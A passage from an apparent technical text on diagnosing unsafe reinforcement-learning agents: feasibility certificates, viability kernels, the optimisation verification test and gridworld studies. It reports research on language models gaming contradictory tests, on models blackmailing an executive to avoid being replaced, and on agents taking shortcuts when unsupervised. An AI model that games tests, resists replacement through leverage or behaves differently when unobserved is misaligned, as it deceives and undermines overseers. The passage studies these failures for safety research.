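Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, develop such certificates for requirements on long-run averages and on the probability of reaching certain states. A requirement of the second kind might be to reach a goal with probability at least 0.9 while keeping the probability of an error at or below 0.2. They want certificates because the software that checks such requirements has contained bugs, and with a certificate the designer only has to trust the arithmetic. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an algorithm that returns a certificate for the second kind of requirement, whether the answer is yes or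 no.

The weights also help the designer decide what to change. If a condition has a weight of zero, the contradiction doesn't depend on it, and dropping it won't help. The certificate for the monitoring problem uses the two minimums and the total time, but none of the conditions about moves. Adding a door between regions 1 and 2 therefore wouldn't help, but adding a second guard would solve the problem. The certificate for the demand for 60% in region 0 does depend on the moves, and the designer could fix that problem by letting the agent stay in region 0.

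### Failure states and the viability kernel

Many safety requirements concern failure states, such as a collision or a fall, rather than shares of time. The agent must never enter these states. Starting outside them isn't enough, because the agent may already be unable to avoid them. For example, a car can be ten metres from a wall but going too fast to stop.

The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) calls the states outside it unviable. If the agent starts in an unviable state, no safe policy exists.

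On a small grid, the designer can find the kernel by hand. Suppose a boat is on a river with three rows and four columns, and the fourth column is a waterfall. In the water, the current carries the boat one column to the right at every step, and the boat can steer up a row, down a row or straight on. The first two cells of the top row are docks, where the boat can stay indefinitely.

The designer first removes the failure states, which are the three waterfall cells. Each pass then removes every cell that has no action certain to keep the boat inside the remaining set:

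1. From any cell in column 3, every move goes over the waterfall, so all three cells go.
2. From the two water cells in column 2, every move leads to column 3, so they go too. The dock in column 2 remains because the boat can stay there.
3. From row 3 of column 1, the boat can only reach the water cells just removed, so this cell goes. From row 2 it can steer up to the dock, so that cell remains.
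4. Nothing more goes, and the procedure ends.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | viable (dock) | viable (dock) | out in pass 1 | waterfall |
| Row 2 | viable | out in pass 2 | out in pass 1 | waterfall |
| Row 3 | out in pass 3 | out in pass 2 | out in pass 1 | waterfall |

Only three of the nine cells outside the waterfall are viable. A boat that starts in row 3 of column 1 has three steps before it falls, and it looks safe during the first two. The table is also a certificate that the other six cells are not viable, since anyone can check that every move from a removed cell leads to the waterfall or to a cell removed earlier. For a boat that starts in row 2 of column 1, the procedure gives a reference policy of steering up and staying at the dock.

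Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the procedure as

Kₖ₊₁ = Kₖ ∩ Pre(Kₖ)

where K₀ contains every state that isn't a failure, and Pre(K) contains every state with an action that leads into K with probability 1. They prove that the shrinking sets converge to the viability kernel even when there are infinitely many states, under mild conditions such as a transition rule without sudden jumps.

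The kernel includes only states from which safety is certain. If steering up failed one time in ten, row 2 of column 1 would drop out, even though the boat would reach the dock 90% of the time. A designer who can accept some risk should use a linear programme that limits the probability of failure.

Even with reliable steering, only one of the three moves from that cell is viable, so a single mistake is fatal. Massiani and colleagues studied agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices random. In a grid with a cliff, these agents stayed further from the edge when the bonus was larger, although they took longer to reach the target. They were also generally safer when the researchers added more noise to their actions than they had in training. A reference policy of this kind is more useful than one that survives only if every move goes right.

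### Large and unknown environments

The linear programme needs a variable for every pair of state and action, which is far too many for a video game or a language model. The easiest way to show that such a large environment permits safe behaviour is to find an example of it, such as Roy and colleagues' five-requirement agent. A designer could also write a safe policy by hand or ask a person to control the agent.

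An example of safe behaviour must come from the same environment the agent faces. A person with a full view of the arena may be able to act safely where an agent with a narrow camera can't. Failing to find an example proves very little, because the search may have missed one.

Sometimes the environment is small enough but the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities and must estimate them from samples. The number of samples needed can then depend on the margin, which is how far the best policy can exceed the required minimum. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studies a learner that can query a simulator about any state and action. The learner aims to get within ε of the best return while meeting a requirement on a long-run average. If it may miss the requirement by up to ε, the number of samples grows roughly as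 1/ε². If it must meet the requirement exactly, the number grows as 1/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the margin. Ignoring constants, that is about 100 times as many samples for a margin of 0.1 and about 10,000 times as many for a margin of 0.01. Wei and colleagues also prove that the extra factor is unavoidable in the worst case.

A designer can't use the learner to find out whether a safe policy exists, because the exact version works only if the margin is already known to be positive. As the margin shrinks to zero, the number of samples it needs grows without limit, so samples alone can't distinguish a requirement that is just achievable from one that is just out of reach. The learner also returns a probability distribution over policies, then draws one at the start and follows it forever, like the coin-tossing guard.

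Wang and Zhang adapted the shrinking-set procedure for cases where the designer has only a fixed set of recordings. Their method keeps a state if the recordings suggest that, often enough, a step from it causes no violation and leads to another state still in the set. If the environment has no randomness and the method's estimates are accurate enough, every state that remains is viable. But the method can miss viable states. If no boat in the recordings ever steered up from row 2 of column 1, there would be no evidence for keeping that cell. A wrong removal is permanent and can cause others upstream. The method can therefore supply a reference policy, but its failure to find a viable start state does not certify that none exists.

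Recordings that contain few accidents cause the opposite mistake. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose operators step in whenever it is about to hit something. The last recorded states contain no collisions, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. Existing methods tend to treat these states as safe, which makes the estimated kernel too large.

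Xue and colleagues give a language model a description of the task and have it write a rule for recognising danger. They then simulate what would have happened without the intervention, using a model of the robot's movements learned from the recordings. The rule is deliberately cautious, so it also marks states near the dangerous ones. This reduced violations in their tests, but a cautious rule can make a possible task look impossible. A designer who gets an empty set this way should check how much the extra caution contributed to that result.

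### Demanding safety and success together

Often the environment permits safe behaviour and permits success, but not both at once. Suppose the boat starts in row 2 of column 1 and must collect a parcel from row 2 of column 3. It can reach the parcel by going straight on, or survive by steering to the dock. If the requirement includes collecting the parcel, no policy counts as safe.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates this situation on purpose for language models that write code. It takes existing programming tasks, each with a written description and automated tests, and uses a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the description. In one version, two tests require different answers for the same input, for example that a function return both 4 and 5 when given 2. No honest function can do that, so the pair of tests is enough to prove that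 the task has no honest solution. In the other version, a single test requires an answer that the description rules out.

The instructions gave the description priority over the tests, so any model that passed the tests must have broken the rules. For the larger tasks, which involved repairing real software, the researchers also ran the known correct solution against the altered tests. They discarded any task where that solution passed, or where the unchanged code passed.

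On these larger tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5 broke the rules 54% of the time and o3, another OpenAI model, did so 49% of the time. A model in this environment could not both follow the rules and pass the tests, but it could always follow the rules by writing a correct program and letting the tests fail. The ideal score on the benchmark is therefore zero.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect on how often models broke the rules. On the shorter programming tasks with conflicting tests, the loosest instructions told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible. The strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. GPT-5 broke the rules 92% of the time under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the larger tasks, letting models resubmit after a failed test raised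 the average rate from 33% to 38%, which suggests that repeated failure makes rule-breaking more likely.

Zhong and colleagues then let the models end an attempt by submitting a short message that flagged the task for a human. Rule-breaking on the larger tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It fell far less for Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model. The option reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks by a fairly small amount.

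The option to stop helps designers diagnose unsafe behaviour as well as fix it. Once a model has an explicit and acceptable way to stop, a designer can't attribute the remaining rule-breaking to the environment. Most of GPT-5's failures went away when the designer stopped requiring a pass, but most of Claude Opus 4.1's must have some other cause.

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested a similar option on 12 language models that used simulated tools such as bank accounts and door locks. In each of the 144 scenarios, the user's instructions left out something important, so acting on a guess could cause harm. In one set of prompts, the researchers only mentioned that the model could quit. In another, they told it that it must quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information.

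| Prompt | Average change in safety (scale 0 to 3) | Average change in helpfulness (scale 0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions that the model may quit | +0.17 | −0.007 |
| Says when the model must quit | +0.40 | −0.03 |

Individual models differed widely from the averages. With explicit instructions, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, never quit and became slightly less safe. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that a model can abandon most of its tasks without becoming less helpful because the models mostly quit tasks they would have got wrong anyway. The scores may also be inaccurate, since a language model judged both safety and helpfulness.

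Quitting in this study was functionally the same as giving a final answer explaining why the model can't safely continue. The instructions probably mattered more than the new action. A designer who adds a stop option should therefore tell the agent when to use it, and shouldn't assume it will work equally well for every model.

### The dispute over blackmail scenarios

Whether an agent had a safe option is also central to a dispute about some well-known tests of language models. In 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models the role of an email agent at a fictional company. Each model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it, and that he was having an affair. The researchers deliberately closed off the ethical ways of preventing the replacement. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out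 of reach, and that his likely successors agreed with him.

When the replacement also threatened a goal the model had been given, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. When there was neither a threat nor a conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

Critics argued that the scenario was a thought experiment designed to make blackmail as appealing as possible, and that many sane people would also choose blackmail in that position. One compared it to putting a model in a trolley problem, watching it pull the lever and reporting that it commits murder. Another objected that the researchers never said what real situation the scenario represented, so it was hard to know whether the behaviour would do harm in practice.

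The researchers agreed that the scenario was unrealistic, but replied that they wanted to prove such situations exist, because they had trained the models not to behave this way and the training had failed. They didn't want a model to blackmail anyone, even when no compromise was available. They also pointed to a version in which the replacement would pursue the same goals, leaving self-preservation as the only apparent motive. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 86% of those runs. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that the models faced "binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments usually offer more alternatives.

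If the requirement is only not to blackmail anyone, the environment permitted safe behaviour, because a model could do nothing and accept being replaced. In Anthropic's published demonstration, the model listed that option before choosing blackmail. The researchers had made it impossible for the model to avoid harm and also protect its goal. The critics are right that this makes the blackmail rates a poor guide to ordinary use, but the models still had a choice. A designer who saw these results in a sweep should look for a cause other than a lack of safe options.

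One critic rewrote the scenario to be more realistic and ran it 30 times with Claude Opus 4. The model blackmailed the executive only once, but in about half the runs it tried to undermine the replacement in other ways. The instructions had asked it to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the critic removed that request from one rewritten version, the model showed no sign of self-preservation in ten runs. Removing it from the original scenario did not stop the blackmail.

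Later models show that safe behaviour was possible in the original scenario too. In 2026 tests of 22 models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never used blackmail, even when told that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 used it in 94% of runs. The low scores are weaker evidence of how these models would behave in real use, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also scored zero, explicitly recognised the scenario as a test.

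### Changing the environment or the requirement

A designer who has established that no safe policy exists can add an action that stops the agent or hands control to a human. If the boat had an anchor that worked anywhere in the water, every cell outside the waterfall would be viable. But stopping must be safe, which it may not be for a car on a motorway. The new action must also satisfy the requirement. A guard who stops and calls for help still hasn't watched either room for the required 60% of the time, so the designer would need to change the requirement to "meet both minimums or report that you can't".

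Even then, if an agent earns more by cheating than by stopping, optimisation will favour a policy that cheats, and the problem is now the reward. If stopping earns too much, the agent may stop all the time, so the designer should check how often it stops on tasks known to be solvable.

When the problem is the agent's starting state, the designer can exclude unviable start states. The boat could always set off from row 2 of column 1, or from a dock. This works only if the designer controls the start in real use as well as in training. Nobody can guarantee, for example, that a robot won't get a hard push that leaves it in an unviable state.

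When no safe behaviour is possible, the designer can ask for the least harmful one. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a filter that corrects a robot's actions before the robot carries them out. When the filter finds a safe action, it makes a small correction, and when it finds none, it aims for the action with the lowest predicted peak harm. After a light push, a humanoid robot regained its balance while keeping clear of boxes that represented a person. After a strong push, it gave up its balance and fell away from the boxes. The filter relies on a learned estimate of what is safe, so a safe action may exist even when the filter finds none.

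The remaining option is to relax the requirement, and the linear programme can find the smallest change that works. The designer replaces each minimum cᵢ with cᵢ − t and finds the smallest t that gives a solution. In the monitoring problem with both minimums at 0.6, the relaxed minimums add up to 1.2 − 2t. This total must be no more than 1, so the smallest t is 0.1, which lowers both minimums to 0.5.

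With minimums of exactly 0.5, the agent still has no time to move between the regions, so the designer has to lower them slightly further. With minimums of 0.49, the agent can stay in each region for 49 steps on average and spend the remaining 2% of its time in region 0. A larger margin would be better, because a safe policy takes more training to learn when the margin is small.

Lowering both minimums equally is only one choice. If room 1 matters more, the designer could keep its minimum at 0.6 and lower the other to 0.39. Solving the programme shows which minimums are achievable, but not which room matters more. Whoever set the original requirement should decide that, because any relaxation means accepting behaviour they had called unsafe.

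## When the optimiser misses the safe behaviour that the reward favours

A reward can favour safe behaviour and still produce an unsafe agent, because the optimiser may never find the behaviour that earns the most reward. To detect this, the designer needs a reference policy, either written by hand or taken from the linear programme in the previous section.

In the monitoring problem, suppose c1 is 1/4 and c2 is 0, so the agent must spend at least a quarter of its time in region 1 and may ignore region 2. The designer sets w1 to 0.5 and w2 to 0. For these weights, which were among the nine in the sweep with the 51-step test, the best behaviour was to alternate between regions 0 and 1. Alternating earns 0.75 per step and puts the agent in region 1 half the time, well above the required quarter, so this reward is still a safe member.

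Suppose the optimiser is a Q-learning program that always takes the action with the highest estimated return. All its estimates start at zero, and it breaks ties by taking the last option in the table of moves, so from region 0 it goes to region 2. It earns 1 for the step in region 0, which raises its estimate for that move above zero. Its estimate for going to region 1 stays at zero, so it never tries region 1. In region 2 the last option is to return to region 0, and the program soon learns to do that every time. It ends up alternating between regions 0 and 2, which earns 0.5 per step and is unsafe.

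Sweeping over w1 makes no difference because the program never enters region 1 and so never collects w1. It learns the same behaviour whether w1 is 0.5 or 500. The designer sees the same unsafe agent at every weight and could easily conclude that this kind of reward doesn't work.

### The optimisation verification test

Andrew Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018) describes a simple check for this, called the optimisation verification test. The designer scores the reference policy and the learned policy with the same reward. If the reference policy scores higher, the optimiser is at fault, because it missed a better-scoring policy. If the reference policy scores the same or lower, the fault lies with the reward. In the monitoring example, the reference policy scores 0.75 and the learned policy 0.5, so the designer should work on the optimiser.

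Ng first explains the test with speech recognition. A program transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". It searches for the sentence with the highest score, but there are too many sentences to check them all. If the correct sentence scores higher than the program's output, the search missed it. Otherwise the scoring is wrong, and a better search won't help.

His example from reinforcement learning is a helicopter that must land with its engine off. The designer compares the learned landing with a human pilot's. The pilot only has to be better than the agent, so the designer can use the test in environments where nobody knows the optimal policy.

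Each comparison diagnoses only one failure, so for a system that makes many errors, Ng recommends testing each error and counting how many come from the scoring and how many from the search. If 95% come from the scoring, even a perfect search would remove only about 5% of the errors. In a sweep, the designer should repeat the test at every weight, because changing the weight changes both scores.

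The helicopter in Ng's lecture *Advice for applying Machine Learning* learns in a simulator, so the simulator is another possible source of failure. If the helicopter flies well in the simulator but badly in reality, the simulator is wrong. Comparing its score with the pilot's makes sense only if it also flies badly in the simulator.

### When the test gives the wrong answer

Suppose the reference policy has a return of 5 and the learned policy has a return of 4. The test points to the optimiser, which did miss a better policy. But if there is also an unsafe policy with a return of 9, a better optimiser would find that one, and the agent would still be unsafe.

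The opposite mistake is possible too. A reference policy may lose to the learned policy only because it is a poor choice of reference, when another safe policy would have won. The monitoring problem can produce both mistakes. In this table c1 is 1/4 and c2 is 0 throughout, and all the learned policies are unsafe:

| w1 and w2 | Reference policy | Learned policy | Best policy overall | Test points to | Actual fault |
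|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 | alternate 0 and 1: 0.75 | alternate 0 and 2: 0.5 | alternate 0 and 1: 0.75 (safe) | optimiser | optimiser |
| 0.2 and 0.5 | alternate 0 and 1: 0.6 | stay in 2: 0.5 | alternate 0 and 2: 0.75 (unsafe) | optimiser | reward |
| 0.5 and 0 | stay in 1: 0.5 | alternate 0 and 2: 0.5 | alternate 0 and 1: 0.75 (safe) | reward | optimiser |

The full comparison is between the best return of any safe policy and the best return of any policy at all:

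- If the best safe return is lower, every optimal policy is unsafe, and the designer has to change the reward.
- If the two are equal, at least one optimal policy is safe. The reward is a safe member if no unsafe policy reaches the same return, and a tied member if one does.

Neither number depends on what the optimiser learned. In a small environment, the designer can calculate both by using the linear programme from the previous section to maximise the return, once with the safety requirements and once without them. This checks only one reward at a time, and a proof for every reward in the family needs the methods of a later section.

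In a large environment the designer usually can't calculate either number, and has to rely on the policies that people or optimisers have found. The simple test is still useful there, within limits. If the reference policy scores higher than the optimiser's policy, the optimiser has certainly fallen short, but fixing it may not make the agent safe. If the reference policy scores lower, the designer should look for a higher-scoring safe policy before giving up on the reward.

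### The rewarding pit

The pit example from *Q-Learning Lab* is small enough for the full comparison. The agent moves on a five-by-five grid. It starts in one corner, and the goal, worth 10 points, is eight steps away in the opposite corner. Two pits are each four steps from the start. Reaching the goal or a pit ends the episode, and every other step subtracts 0.1 points. The optimiser discounts rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step.

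If R is the reward for falling into a pit, the two best routes are worth

goal: 10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.38

pit: R × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 0.857R − 0.285

These are equal when R is 7.774, the threshold given earlier.

At both +5 and +20, every agent learned to head for a pit. Value iteration was used to find out why. It starts from a guess at each cell's value and recalculates that value from the neighbouring cells until the values stop changing. This gives the optimal policy without trial and error.

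| Pit reward | Value of the goal route | Value of the pit route | Optimal policy | Seeds that learned to head for a pit | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 6.38 | 4.00 | go to the goal | 10 of 10 | optimiser |
| +20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | go to a pit | 10 of 10 | reward |

At +5, every training episode ended in a pit. The pits are closer than the goal and end the episode, so the agent rarely got far enough to learn the value of reaching the goal. All ten seeds had this difficulty, so their agreement is not evidence of which policy the reward favours.

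With the walk to the goal as the reference policy, the optimisation verification test would have given the right answer both times. But the designer must use the same discount as the optimiser. At a pit reward of 8, the pit route is worth 6.57 with the discount, more than the route to the goal, so an optimiser that heads for the pit is working correctly. A designer who added up the rewards without the discount would get 9.3 for the goal and 7.7 for the pit, and would wrongly blame the optimiser.

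### Language models on small grids

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces a set of small grid environments. Like those of Krakovna and colleagues, they score the agent with both a reward and a hidden performance function. The two scores are identical in some environments and differ in others.

If the visible reward and the hidden score are identical, the policy with the highest reward is also the one the designers want, so the reward can't be the cause of bad behaviour. A perfect optimiser may still produce an unsafe agent when the two differ. Leike and colleagues trained two agents that learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score. They considered this unsurprising because nothing in the agents' design addressed the difference.

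Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the grids to text and trained language models on four of them. They used open Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The training algorithm, GRPO, has a model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the others.

| Environment | Are the two scores identical? | What the trained models did | Likely fault |
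|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional Shift | yes | learned the task | none |
| Island Navigation | yes | mostly walked into water | optimiser |
| Boat Race | no | stepped back and forth on one tile | reward (a tie) |
| Absent Supervisor | no | took a forbidden shortcut | reward |

The faults in the last column come from applying the full comparison and differ in part from Çağatan and Zhao's explanation. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration, because the models quickly found a strategy that earned some reward and settled on it before discovering the safe one.

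That explanation fits Island Navigation. The agent earns about 45 points for reaching a goal without stepping into water. Both the goal and the water end the episode, and the models apparently confused the two. Each step costs a point, so an attempt that ended quickly in the water scored better than one that wandered for 50 steps. GRPO therefore reinforced walking into the water, even though reaching the goal would have scored far higher.

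Poor exploration can't be the whole explanation in Boat Race, where the agent is supposed to complete laps of a square track. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes a reward of 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and a penalty of 1 point per step. Arrow tiles alternate with plain corners, so an agent running laps earns +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on. An agent that repeatedly steps clockwise onto one arrow tile and back earns the same sequence.

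Over 50 steps, an agent that runs laps and one that goes back and forth would each earn 25 points. Even an optimiser that explored everything would therefore have no reason to choose laps, although Çağatan and Zhao call running laps the globally optimal policy. Their measured scores were also close, at about 24 for a large model that ran laps and 22 for the trained models that went back and forth. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) also reports that agents trained on this reward find the back-and-forth trick by themselves. It gets well-behaved agents by training on the true score instead, which counts progress around the track.

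The reward is also at fault in Absent Supervisor. A shortcut to the goal crosses a tile that the agent is supposed to avoid, but the reward penalises this only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns the most reward. The 14-billion-parameter model behaved unsafely because the optimiser had worked. Its visible reward reached about 40, close to the estimated maximum, while its hidden score was only about 25.

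Çağatan and Zhao tried several fixes besides larger models, and none reliably solved the problem:

- A training method that gives credit to individual steps rather than whole attempts made no difference in Absent Supervisor or Island Navigation.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it.
- Letting the model see its last ten steps instead of two didn't help in Absent Supervisor.
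- A small bonus for keeping choices random changed almost nothing in any of the four environments, and a bonus ten times larger made the models' output incoherent.

They conclude that fixing such failures may take more than standard improvements to exploration and credit assignment. But most of this evidence comes from environments where we would expect no improvement to the optimiser to work. With the exploration prompt, for instance, the model explored more at first, then found the shortcut and kept using it, which is what the reward favours. Only Island Navigation shows how hard it is to repair a real optimiser failure. One run of the largest model reached the goal there, but the other runs at that size didn't do so reliably.

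One model in the study behaved safely because it misunderstood the environment. Before the training experiments, Çağatan and Zhao tested some larger models, including Qwen3-235B-Thinking, in an environment with an off switch. The path to the goal crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of shutting the agent down for the rest of the episode. Pressing a button disables the shutdown and gives the highest expected reward, but the designers want the agent to leave the button alone. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a near-perfect hidden score of 41 but a visible reward of −1.6. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an item to collect. When it walked onto the tile and could no longer move, it concluded that it had picked the item up.

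By the definition used here, that policy was safe in that environment, but only because the model hadn't learned how to earn more reward. Further training on the same reward could teach it to press the button. A designer who trained it further, assuming that better optimisation always makes an agent safer, would make matters worse.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Sometimes a reward works with one optimiser and fails with another. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied this in a small grid game where the agent must eat as often as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. The reward has four adjustable numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

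They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards from this family and ranked the rewards by how much the agents ate. Then they repeated the training with a different learning rate, which controls how far each new experience changes the estimates. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.11, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Changing the discount gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. The learning-rate result is better evidence of an optimiser effect, because changing the discount can also change which policy is optimal.

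The results also depended on the algorithm. Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms on 107 rewards written by experts, all of which favoured the right behaviour at least in the easier layouts of the grid. With one of these rewards, agents trained with DDQN were fed for an average of 232,055 steps over the whole of training, while agents trained with A2C, another standard algorithm, were fed for an average of only 107 steps. Thirty more runs of each still showed a gap, though a smaller one. A designer who ran the sweep only with A2C would have rejected a reward that worked well with DDQN.

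Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this game. The researchers could assess overfitting for 22 participants, and 15 of these (68%) submitted a reward that did much worse than another they had tried when used with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN but submitted one that scored 1,031.

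Faulty rewards were common too. Booth and colleagues used value iteration to find the best policy under each submitted reward, and found that 53% of the participants had written a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts. One such reward made it optimal to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants had set the four numbers by judging how good each condition was in itself, without considering how the rewards would add up over time.

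In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 13 said they had changed the reward when their agent's performance levelled off too low, 11 said they had changed the algorithm or its settings, and some had done both. Either change could be right, but without a test like Ng's, choosing between them is largely guesswork.

### Penalties that discourage exploration

A strong penalty can stop an agent from learning a task even when the reward favours doing it safely. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, provide examples in six 3D environments based on the video game Doom. In one of them, Remedy Rush, the agent has to collect health items and avoid harmful ones. Tomilin et al. designed every environment so that the agent can always avoid penalties, which rules out the environment as the cause of failure.

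In the strict version of the benchmark, a single violation ends the episode or wipes out much of the agent's progress. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents on this version with PPOLag, a method that adjusts the penalty weight during training. In five of the six environments, the agents learned to avoid violations by barely doing the task, so they earned almost no reward. Their average reward in Remedy Rush was 0.01, compared with 18.09 for agents trained to ignore safety.

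The reward can't explain why an agent learns to do nothing, because picking up one health item and touching nothing harmful earns more, however large the penalty is. But an agent that is still learning will touch harmful items by accident, and if the penalty for each accident is very large, it may learn to avoid all items before it learns to tell them apart.

The exception was Precipice Plunge, in which the agent climbs down into a cave and must avoid long falls. PPOLag agents earned 194.4, compared with 38.4 for the agents that ignored safety, whose first leap ended the episode. The task may be easier to explore because every small step down earns an immediate reward.

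The results from the ordinary version, which allows a limited amount of cost, are detailed enough to run the optimisation verification test. In Remedy Rush, agents trained with a fixed penalty weight of 1 earned a reward of 28.21 at a cost of 6.75, for a total of 21.46. Agents trained with PPOPID, another method that adjusts the weight, earned 38.19 at a cost of 4.90, within the limit. Under the fixed-weight reward, their total would be 33.29. The fixed-weight optimiser therefore missed a safer policy that scores higher under its own reward. There may be an unsafe policy that scores higher still, so this doesn't prove that a better optimiser would have produced a safe agent.

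Tomilin and colleagues also ran agents with a larger set of controls, including sideways movement and finer turning. More options shouldn't lower the best achievable return, but they made the task harder to learn, and PPOLag agents did much worse with them. In Remedy Rush, their reward fell from 36.37 to 24.96.

### Repairing the optimiser

A good first step is to solve a small copy of the environment exactly, using value iteration. If this finds a safe policy but the usual optimiser doesn't, the designer can debug the optimiser on the copy, where the optimal policy is known. If value iteration finds an unsafe policy, the designer should examine the reward first.

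The copy has to keep whatever makes the full environment difficult. In Booth and colleagues' game, 83% of participants wrote a reward that favoured the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% wrote one that still did so when food and water were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only the easier layout would have approved many faulty rewards.

The designer can also start training from the reference policy, for example by first training the agent to imitate it, so the agent doesn't have to discover safe behaviour by chance. In the monitoring problem, if the Q-learning program starts with accurate estimates for alternating between regions 0 and 1, it will keep alternating between them.

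Starting from the reference policy also helps diagnose the case where the safe policy has a return of 5 and an unsafe one has a return of 9. If the agent abandons safe behaviour during training and its return rises, the reward is at fault. If the agent stays safe, that is encouraging but not conclusive, because the optimiser may have failed to find the unsafe policy.

When the agent never tries the safe behaviour, the direct fix is better exploration. The program in the monitoring problem would visit region 1 if it took a random action one time in ten, or if its initial estimates were higher than any return it could get. In the second case, each move it tried would turn out worse than expected, so the untried moves would look better. In the pit example, the designer could start some episodes next to the goal, so that the agent learns the goal's value before it learns to head for a pit.

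Starting with easier versions of the task can also help an agent explore. Tomilin and colleagues trained some PPOPID agents for 100 million steps on each of three difficulty levels, from easiest to hardest, and others for 300 million steps on the hardest level alone. On the hardest level of Remedy Rush, the agents trained on all three levels earned a reward of 18.82, compared with 6.65 for the others. For the strict version of the benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues suggest starting with a generous cost limit and gradually reducing it to zero, but they haven't tested this.

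Running more seeds helps when success depends on luck. If the program in the monitoring problem broke ties at random, it would go to region 2 first in half of all runs and get stuck there. Ten seeds would almost certainly produce at least one safe agent, because the chance of all ten getting stuck is about one in a thousand. But with the fixed rule for breaking ties, every seed gives the same result. All ten seeds in the pit example failed too. When every seed fails in the same way, the designer should change how the agent explores or try a different algorithm.

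## What a finite number of failed rewards says about the untried ones

Suppose the designer has ruled out the evaluator, the environment and the optimiser as causes of the unsafe behaviour. Then none of the tested rewards is safe, but an untried one in the family might be. How strongly the failures count against that possibility depends on how the designer chose which rewards to test and on how the optimal policy changes from one reward to the next.

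### A bound on the share of safe members

Suppose the designer draws n rewards at random from the family and they all fail. If a share p of the family were safe members, each draw would miss them with probability 1 − p, and all n draws would miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true share were larger than this, at least one draw would pass more than 95% of the time. The designer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is below p. Ten failures put it below 26%, 50 failures below about 6%, and 300 failures below 1%. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The rule of thumb for false-alarm rates has the same origin.)

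The bound doesn't depend on the number of adjustable weights in the reward, but safe rewards may well be rarer when there are more weights. If each of three weights had to fall in the right tenth of its range, only one reward in 1,000 would be safe, and the designer would need about 3,000 random draws for a 95% chance of finding a safe one.

The bound limits how common safe rewards can be, but it can't rule them out. If 4% of the family were safe, about the rate of good runs in the 49-run video-game sweep, 50 random draws would still all fail 13% of the time. In some families, the only weights that work are a single tied point, which random draws will almost never hit.

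The share also depends on how the designer draws the weights. Suppose penalties above 111 are safe and smaller ones aren't, as in the satellite example below.

| How the designer draws the penalty | Share of draws that are safe |
|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 1,000 | 89% |
| Evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 1,000 | 24% |
| Evenly between 0 and 100 | 0% |

A designer who draws penalties only from 0 to 100 and sees 1,000 failures could correctly conclude that fewer than 0.3% of the penalties in that range are safe, but those failures are no evidence about a penalty of 200.

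A hand-chosen grid gives no such bound, because its points aren't random draws. Penalties of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 would all fail here. Treating them as four random draws from 0 to 1,000 would put the safe share below 53%, when it is really 89%. Roy and colleagues' 343 failures also came from a grid, so they don't put the safe share below 0.9%, as 343 failed random draws would. With a single weight, a grid of failures does rule out any range of safe weights within its span that is wider than the gaps between its points.

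### Why nine failures can be one failure

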